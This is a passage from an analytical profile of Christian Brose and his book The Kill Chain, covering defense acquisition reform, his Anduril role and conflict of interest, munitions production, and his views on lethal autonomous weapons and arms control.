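Some of the book's evidence comes from Brose's work for McCain. Around 2017, while Congress was fighting over budget caps, he and his colleagues arranged for the defense analyst David Ochmanek to brief senators on how American forces compared with China's. Brose told the Brookings panel that specialists in the Pentagon already understood the problem, but most of Congress did not. For the senators who attended, it was "a pretty stark dose of reality." Brose is a good witness to how little senators knew, but his account of how a war would go relies on analysts' simulations.

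He also blamed Congress for part of the failure. One set of committees authorizes defense programs and another provides the money. Brose said separate Pentagon offices dealt with the two sets and were not allowed to talk to one another, which let the Pentagon play the committees off against each other. He had spent "countless hours" negotiating with the other side and came to favor merging the two processes.

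Brose disagreed with McCain about earmarks, the sums that members of Congress direct to particular projects. McCain opposed them as a source of corruption, and Congress had banned them. Brose accepted that they had been abused but thought the ban went too far. He said the Predator drone began as an earmark when the Air Force did not want unmanned aircraft. He would have allowed earmarks again if the public could see who had requested each one and why.

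One of his examples was a success. The Air Force had planned to replace JSTARS, its aging fleet of radar planes that track targets on the ground. Brose said the committee and the Pentagon stopped the replacement by working together. Many people had assumed Congress would never give it up because too many jobs depended on it.

Justin Lynch wrote in the Modern War Institute's *Christian Brose, The Kill Chain* that Brose often sounded like a "passive observer" of a system in which he had held considerable power. The criticism is partly fair, since Brose had managed four defense authorization acts and still described the system as failing. He told the House that, as staff director, he could not have said how many new technologies were reaching the troops, and that if he had his old job back, he would want a "baseball card" on each program's record. The idea is useful, but it is reasonable to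 ask why the committee did not demand something like it while he was there.

### The advice to "buy more"

At the House hearing, Brose put his case to the people who write defense law. In *Supercharging the Innovation Base* (Brose, 2020), he said the number of major defense firms had fallen from 107 at the end of the Cold War to five by the end of the 1990s. Of the new companies that sought government work between 2001 and 2016, 40 percent were gone after three years and nearly 80 percent after ten. He said every other technology sector had produced more than a hundred startups worth over $1 billion, while national security had produced two, SpaceX and Palantir.

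He blamed incentives. The Pentagon handed out many small research contracts, but few of them led to a large order, so investors put their money elsewhere. Recent laws had made small contracts easier to get than ever, yet it had "never been harder" for a new company to displace an established program and win a big one. He advised the government to hold open competitions, "pick winners" and buy more of what new companies were already building. He did not want it to act like a venture capitalist, because he expected private investors to supply the money once they saw real sales.

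The figures on companies that left are harder to interpret than they look. A company may stop working for the government because it failed, was bought or found better customers, and only some of those are problems for the Pentagon to solve.

Raj Shah, who had run the Pentagon's office for working with technology companies, agreed about large contracts but thought the government also had to get involved early. He said his office had asked a company that analyzed data on energy equipment, and had never done defense work, to predict when parts on a military aircraft would fail. The company had just won a contract worth nearly $100 million to extend the work to other aircraft. Shah doubted it would have built what the military needed without that early contact. His example is a good argument for keeping some of the small contracts Brose disparaged, provided the successful ones lead to larger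 contracts.

### Reception and military objections

People in the defense world received the book warmly. David Ignatius of the *Washington Post* called it "the most provocative critique of U.S. defense policy I've read in years," Intelligent Aerospace (2020) reported. Cook thought it should be required reading for military officers. General Charles Q. Brown cited it in "Accelerate Change or Lose," the paper he issued in August 2020 when he became the Air Force's chief of staff, according to Sakata's Japanese air force study, also titled *The Kill Chain*.

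Lynch's main objection was that Brose confused winning battles with winning wars. If the United States had built Brose's military in the 1990s, Lynch wrote, it might have beaten Saddam Hussein's army even faster in 2003 and then made the same political mistakes. Hammes similarly found too little about strategy and training. Brose had addressed some of this at Brookings, where he said the contest with China went far beyond the military and other kinds of power might matter more. He also wanted better weapons mainly to deter a war. Deterrence is a decent answer for Taiwan or the western Pacific, where stopping an invasion would itself achieve the political goal, but it does not help much with a war like Iraq, where the hardest problems came after the enemy's army had lost.

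Distance is a bigger problem for the plan. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Kill Chain*, Mitchell White, a former Army officer, pointed out that Brose wants large numbers of new weapons in Europe and Asia, and eventually factories there to replace losses. White thought protecting those factories and bases would require much of the dominance that Brose had given up. He also complained that the book neglected cybersecurity, a serious gap in a plan that depends on networks.

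Brose treated the defense of forward bases as one of the problems his yearly competitions should solve. He may be right that cheap interceptors and spreading forces more widely would help. But small, cheap aircraft usually cannot fly very far, so they still have to be carried across the Pacific or stored near China. A competition might find a good way to do that, but proposing one does not yet solve the problem.

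Mara Karlin, a former Pentagon official on the Brookings panel, agreed with most of Brose's diagnosis but doubted that spending would shift. Near the end of the Obama administration, she had considered a shift of perhaps 2 percent a huge win. She thought his plan needed civilian leaders willing to say bluntly what the Pentagon should stop buying, and Brose agreed. She also wanted more about people, a subject he said he had left out because it was "a book unto itself."

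Hammes doubted that the plan could work without a way to change the incentives members of Congress have to protect old weapons. Merging the committees and allowing open earmarks, as Brose proposed at Brookings, would leave members with the same factories in their districts. Earmarks might even make those factories easier to protect. The JSTARS decision shows that Congress can sometimes give up a popular program, but it is only one case, and Congress has done the opposite for decades.

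### The conflict of interest

Brose now worked for a company that sold the sort of technology he was telling the Pentagon to buy, so he had a clear financial reason to want it to follow his advice. He had previously spent nearly four years running the Senate staff that oversaw the Pentagon's programs, and critics call this kind of move the revolving door. Defense News described moves between the armed services committees, the Pentagon and industry as "not uncommon," and found it more notable that he had not gone to a giant such as Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

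He and his publishers mostly disclosed his connection to Anduril. Carnegie's announcement mentioned both the company and the book, and Hachette's author note names both employers. His written testimony for the House hearing gave his title and Anduril's name at the top. The printed list of speakers at Brookings called him only a Carnegie fellow, but O'Hanlon told the audience that Brose worked at Anduril, mistakenly calling him its chief executive, and that he was promoting solutions to problems in the book.

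The law did not prevent Brose from taking the job. Section 207 of title 18 of the US Code bars highly paid Senate employees from lobbying senators or Senate staff on behalf of others for one year after they leave. The rule covers people who earned at least 75 percent of a senator's salary, which would normally include a committee's staff director. It does not stop them from dealing with the Pentagon or the House. Brose's year ended in September 2019, nearly five months before he testified.

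Hammes, Lynch, White and Cook do not accuse Brose of a conflict of interest. Lynch counts his experience in the defense industry among the book's strengths. White comes closest when he complains of "propagandistic language" and says the book swaps one shopping list for another, but he does not mention Anduril. Brose presented his move to Anduril as a continuation of his Senate work, in which he had also tried to bring the Pentagon and technology companies together.

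"The New Revolution in Military Affairs", a 2019 essay by Brose in *Foreign Affairs*, made an early version of the argument in *The Kill Chain*. According to its author note, he adapted it from a paper he gave to the Aspen Strategy Group in August 2018, while he still worked for the Senate. That makes it unlikely that he adopted these views because Anduril paid him, though it does not rule out that he already hoped to work for such a company.

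His job still matters when judging particular recommendations. At the House hearing he named counter-drone systems as an area where the government had fallen behind, and said the subject was "near to my heart in my current life." He also complained that officials had told him they liked his company's work but could not budget for it for two years, by which time "I might not exist." The delay was a problem for many startups as well as for Anduril's sales.

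Brose's warning about China is the easiest part of his case to separate from his employer's interests, because Karlin and others outside Anduril largely shared it. Anduril could also lose the open competitions. His advice to buy more of what new firms were building "right now" deserves more caution, since Anduril was one of those firms and already had products to sell.

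## Chief strategy officer and president of Anduril, 2020 to 2026

Brose testified to a House committee as Anduril's chief strategy officer in December 2024. Anduril made him president on January 23, 2025, and he kept his earlier title. He leads corporate strategy, business development, government relations, communications and international business, according to Intelligence Community News' *Anduril promotes key leaders*. Matthew Steckman also became a president that day and took charge of internal operations and revenue. Brian Schimpf is the chief executive.

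Brose's job includes finding customers (business development) and dealing with Congress and the Pentagon (government relations), so arguing in public for a different kind of military is also part of his work.

He is a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a policy research center at Stanford University, where he works on national security and new technology. He also belongs to the Aspen Strategy Group, a forum for current and former officials and other foreign-policy specialists.

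### A much larger company

Investors valued Anduril at $8.5 billion in 2022 and $14 billion in August 2024 (Fortune, 2024). In May 2026 Brose told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that the company was raising another $5 billion in private capital (*Our Military Is Built for the Wrong Century*, Douthat, 2026). By July 2026 Anduril was a $61 billion company, according to *Anduril rocket motor explodes at Mississippi test site* (Popa, 2026).

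Some of what it now builds:

- The YFQ-44A, or Fury, is an uncrewed jet for the US Air Force that will fly alongside piloted fighters. Brose told the historian Andrew Roberts, in a podcast from the Hoover Institution (2026), that it went from design to first flight in 556 days. Anduril announced in April 2026 that production was starting.
- The factory for the Fury and other weapons, in Columbus, Ohio, opened in early 2026. Stassis gives its size as 5 million square feet.
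- The US Army is to receive thousands of Barracuda-500M cruise missiles under a deal from May 2026.
- The Australian navy chose Anduril to build the Ghost Shark, a large robotic submarine.

Anduril has had setbacks. A rocket motor exploded at its Mississippi test site, which the company called routine, while insiders said the schedule was slipping. Douthat asked Brose about reports that Ukraine had stopped using some Anduril drones, that a counter-drone test in Oregon had started a 22-acre wildfire, and that a Fury had suffered engine trouble. Brose said the engine fire "just didn't happen" and did not go through the other cases. "We fail every single day," he said, and the company pays for about 330,000 acres of test ranges so that it can. This is a good answer about failed tests but a weaker one about equipment that had already reached soldiers. Brose did add that nobody's systems had kept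 working in Ukraine without constant changes.

In October 2026 Anduril moved into the supply chain for crewed ships. Williams (2026) reported in *Anduril wades into traditional shipbuilding arena with major submarine play* that the company would build submarine components at a yard near Baltimore that would be about 40 percent government-owned. A year earlier, in ChinaTalk's *Serious or Not*, Brose had said it would be "catastrophically bad right now" for the government to take stakes in defense contractors, because it would then award contracts to companies it partly owned. The stake is in the yard, not in Anduril, but the government will still be both part owner and customer, which was Brose's objection.

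### From cheap weapons to mass production

Brose told a House Armed Services subcommittee on February 9, 2023, that the future of war was already "a present problem" (*Testimony of Christian Brose*). Cheap drones and better sensors were already helping defenders in Ukraine, the Middle East and Nagorno-Karabakh, the territory Armenia and Azerbaijan had fought over. This was a problem for the US military, which had spent decades preparing to attack over long distances, but it would also be a problem for a Chinese fleet on its way to Taiwan.

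He proposed a "Moneyball Military," named after the book about a baseball team that won with cheap, undervalued players. It was the force of many cheap, connected machines that he already favored, meant more for stopping an invasion than for mounting one. Brose said such systems existed or nearly did, and that Congress could buy large numbers of them for less than 1 percent of the annual defense budget. In *The Kill Chain* he had wanted to set aside 5 percent for his competitions. The testimony includes no quantities or prices, so the 1 percent figure cannot be checked.

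In the same transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *The Future of War* (2023), Pat Ryan, a New York Democrat, asked what the Pentagon should give up. Brose suggested looking at the number of troops, and at some surface warships, infantry fighting vehicles and older fighter jets. But he would not take equipment away until its users had something new.

Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral who testified beside Brose, was more worried about a shortage of expensive missiles. He said he needed 1,000 to 1,200 long-range anti-ship missiles in his war games against China, and the Navy and Air Force had 240. The Pentagon had been asking for 38 to 50 a year. Peter Singer of New America, a think tank, agreed with Brose on small uncrewed systems and wanted to add smart sea mines. But he warned against uncrewed systems that merely copied the costly crewed ones they replaced.

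Brose has been less consistent about what is holding the Pentagon back. In February 2023 he said it already had the authority it needed. That September, *Moneyball Military* (Brose 2023), a paper for Hoover, called the existence of the Pentagon's planning and budgeting system an impediment. Two years later he told ChinaTalk that there was no "process, budgetary, or other roadblock," and that he was unsure how much of the Senate's acquisition reform was needed. Perhaps he means that determined leaders can overrule a bad process, since he told Roberts that they should "drag" new programs through the system. If it takes an unusual leader to do that, fixing the process still seems worthwhile.

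By December 5, 2024, when he addressed the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Brose was talking mainly about factories (Brose, 2024, *Opening Statement of Christian Brose*). War games suggested that the United States would run out of critical munitions in less than a week of war with China, and he said the country's weapons inventory was "literally missing a zero." The fiscal year 2024 budget request had included 118 long-range anti-ship missiles and 34 Tomahawks, the cruise missiles that ships and submarines fire at targets on land.

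He argued that extra money could not solve this, because the weapons' designs ruled out mass production from the start. He said engineers should instead design simple, modular weapons around software so that parts are easy to swap, choose ordinary commercial components, and avoid anything that only a specialist can assemble. Anduril was making the body of one Air Force test vehicle with a process used for fiberglass bathtubs. The Fury has a commercial engine and plain mechanical fasteners. At full rate, the company's first big factory was supposed to employ more than 1,500 people and make tens of thousands of autonomous vehicles and weapons a year, without their explosives and propellants.

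Brose compared a Tesla factory, which makes 4,000 to 5,000 cars a week at $37,000 each, with the JASSM-ER, an air-launched cruise missile produced at a rate of 525 a year for $1.35 million each. The comparison is a bit unfair because Tesla can sell to millions of drivers, whereas the Pentagon planned to buy 550 of these missiles that year, and small orders are one reason for a high price. Anduril has the same problem, because a factory that can build tens of thousands of weapons is cheap to run only if somebody orders them. Singer had told the 2023 hearing that the defense industry did not trust the military to buy cheap systems in bulk.

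### Iran and the Tomahawks

On February 24, 2026, Brose published an op-ed headlined "America Needs a Lot More Weapons." Four days later, the United States and Israel attacked Iran in what the US government called Operation Epic Fury. At a *Washington Post* event in early June, Brose said the United States was struggling against a regional power that "isn't even close to what China would present to us." Iran had taken enormous damage and was still fighting, largely with cheap drones. He said the United States had fired "eight to 10 years of Tomahawk production in a few weeks."

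Brose's Tomahawk figure is hard to verify. He did not say how many missiles he meant, and a week earlier he had told Douthat it was "something like eight years' worth," based on public reports. If a year's production means the 34 missiles in the 2024 request, eight to ten years would be about 270 to 340. But one year's request is a poor measure of production, because orders vary and other buyers take some of the output. His number is best treated as a rough estimate. The general pattern is easier to believe because Montgomery described a similar one in 2023, saying Ukraine had used eight years of Javelin anti-tank missile production in nine months.

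Brose also argues that the Pentagon gets little for its extra money. According to figures from his op-ed, which Roberts quoted, spending on the JASSM family of missiles doubled between fiscal years 2016 and 2026, but production rose by only 14 percent. Spending per missile therefore rose by about 75 percent. Inflation and better versions of the missile would explain some of that increase, though probably not all of it.

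In 2023 Brose told Congress that spending ever more on systems that China could overwhelm with cheaper weapons was "a losing game." By April 2026 his advice had changed. He wanted the Pentagon to buy more of its expensive missiles as well as large numbers of cheap ones, a combination that planners call a "high-low mix." A salvo could then contain a few of the best missiles and many simple ones. He also supported a bigger defense budget because, in his experience, new programs lose out whenever money is short. This position is more cautious and more expensive than his earlier one. It also makes fewer enemies in Congress, which probably helps him in his job running government relations.

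It does answer some of the skeptics. Naval Gazing (2025), a naval history blog, argued that people who expect the latest technology to transform war at once have usually been wrong, and noted that experts declared the battleship obsolete several times before it was. The post was not about Brose, but he would now agree with much of it. He told Roberts that the war in Ukraine had shown that Russia was bad at using tanks, not that tanks were obsolete.

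A more difficult objection is that covering long distances is expensive. Brose accepts that the small drones used in Ukraine would be of limited use in the Pacific, so Anduril is building larger machines with more range. Douthat said the Fury sounded "exquisite," the word Brose uses for weapons that are scarce, sophisticated and hard to produce. Brose agreed that it was high-end but said it cost "a fraction" of an F-35. But an aircraft can be much cheaper than an F-35 and still too expensive to lose by the hundred. Without a price, it is hard to say whether the Fury avoids the mistake Singer warned about.

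### Who decides to use force

Around the time *The Kill Chain* came out, Brose left it unclear whether a person must approve each strike. But in September 2025 he told ChinaTalk that a person should decide whether something on the battlefield is a legitimate military target and whether to attack it, and that machines could do most of the rest.

He allowed for more in the May 2026 interview. Douthat asked what a weapon may do without a human deciding to kill someone, and Brose replied that Pentagon policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons: "You're not not allowed to do that." The Pentagon's directive, reissued in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but it does not define what is appropriate. Brose approved of the policy's breadth.

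Brose thinks the freedom a machine should have depends on the circumstances. He would give it more freedom to shoot down incoming missiles, because people may be too slow and their lives are at risk. A machine that goes out looking for targets should face "a far higher bar." He would also give machines more freedom inside what the US military calls an area of active hostilities, where it has warned everyone else to stay away. His examples of those warned were fishing boats, merchant ships and aircraft. Such warnings work reasonably well at sea, but people who live in a city often cannot leave it, and a warning does not make them legitimate targets.

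Brose told Douthat that opponents of autonomous weapons want to ban them outright, which he called unsophisticated. Some critics want only a partial ban. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, asked governments to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to limit where, when and against what types of target others could be used. These limits overlap with Brose's ideas about war zones and air defense. The disagreement is over whether a machine may ever select a human being to attack, and his general argument against bans does not settle it.

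Douthat also suggested that a human might stay in the process only as "a rubber stamp," since few midlevel soldiers would want to overrule the AI. Brose said he could "absolutely" imagine the United States using lethal autonomous weapons in the way Douthat described, then returned to the subject of declared war zones. He did not explain how a soldier would get the time or confidence to overrule the AI.

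Brose does not think the technology is ready to work without people. In April he described the AI in the Fury as "pretty rudimentary" next to the chatbots people use at home, because a weapon requires much more care. He still compares machines to subordinates, in that a new pilot does not get the hardest missions. Language models had recently made it possible to give a robotic aircraft spoken orders. He wants the human commander to fly near the robotic jets because an enemy could jam the link to a distant headquarters, and he thinks this closeness is important for using them ethically.

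Brose also thought people were exaggerating AI's role in the Iran war, which looked to him more like the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, Bateman and Manson (2026) called it America's "first full-scale AI war" but noted that many details were still hidden. Both descriptions could be accurate, because software can help choose targets that ordinary aircraft and missiles then hit.

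#### Companies and their veto

Brose believes elected officials and the law should set the limits. A company is free to refuse defense work, he argues, but if it accepts, it should not "veto individual use cases." Anduril, for example, could not sell the Pentagon a weapon and then forbid its use in Yemen or its transfer to Israel. He said this was where the AI company Anthropic "went wrong" in its dispute with the Pentagon over how the military might use its models, though he thought there was "plenty of blame to go around."

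He has a good point about democracy, since voters cannot remove a company's executives. But a supplier that sets conditions does not have a veto if the government can buy from someone else. Companies also influence these decisions well before a weapon is used. Brose told Douthat that Anduril sometimes builds a system with its own money and presents it to officials who "probably wouldn't have come up with this" themselves. His department then makes the case for it in Washington.

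Douthat ended by asking about a long war. Armies had turned to poison gas in the First World War, and to bombing cities and then nuclear weapons in the Second. Brose said it would be irresponsible not to fear where the technology could go, and that what people are willing to condone "is going to change based on the circumstances." His answer is candid, but it weakens his case for relying on existing law and doctrine, which would be under the most pressure in a long war.

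### China, arms control and other AI risks

Brose still expects China to give machines more freedom than the United States will. He told ChinaTalk that China's leaders do not trust their subordinates and might prefer robots, which cannot turn against the regime, though he said his understanding of the Chinese military was limited. Leaders who want that much control might also distrust software that behaves unpredictably. He told Douthat that there was some truth in the argument that America would fall behind if it refused to match its rivals, but he did not think this settled the ethical question.

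Brose has little hope for arms control. At the 2023 hearing, Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, worried that without rules for military AI the United States would restrain itself and its adversaries would not. Brose replied that the problem was "less about arms control at the moment" and more about producing weapons. He thought the United States should be open about how it builds these systems, because that would give it the moral high ground, but he doubted that others would follow.

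By 2025 he had expanded his argument. He said that inspectors could count Soviet warheads, but two drones can look identical while one has far better software, and no country would give a rival its source code to check. He added that countries limited chemical weapons only after using them and finding them disappointing.

The verification argument is strong against a treaty that caps the capability of a weapon's software, but weaker against rules on use, such as a ban on targeting people, because investigators can sometimes establish afterward what a weapon did. Brose's history is also selective. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, had mentioned both blinding lasers and chemical weapons, but Brose discussed only chemical weapons. Governments agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had made them a regular weapon.

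Brose has said little about AI beyond the military. In these interviews he did not propose rules for companies that develop general AI models, or discuss whether people could lose control of such systems. He did worry that a foreign government could spy on Americans who hold security clearances by combining stolen records on them with an AI agent that befriends one of them and slowly draws out compromising information. "I would be surprised if it isn't happening," he said. He also told Roberts that the United States would have to reinvent its government institutions to cope with new technology, as he believes it did after the Industrial Revolution, but he did not say which ones or how.
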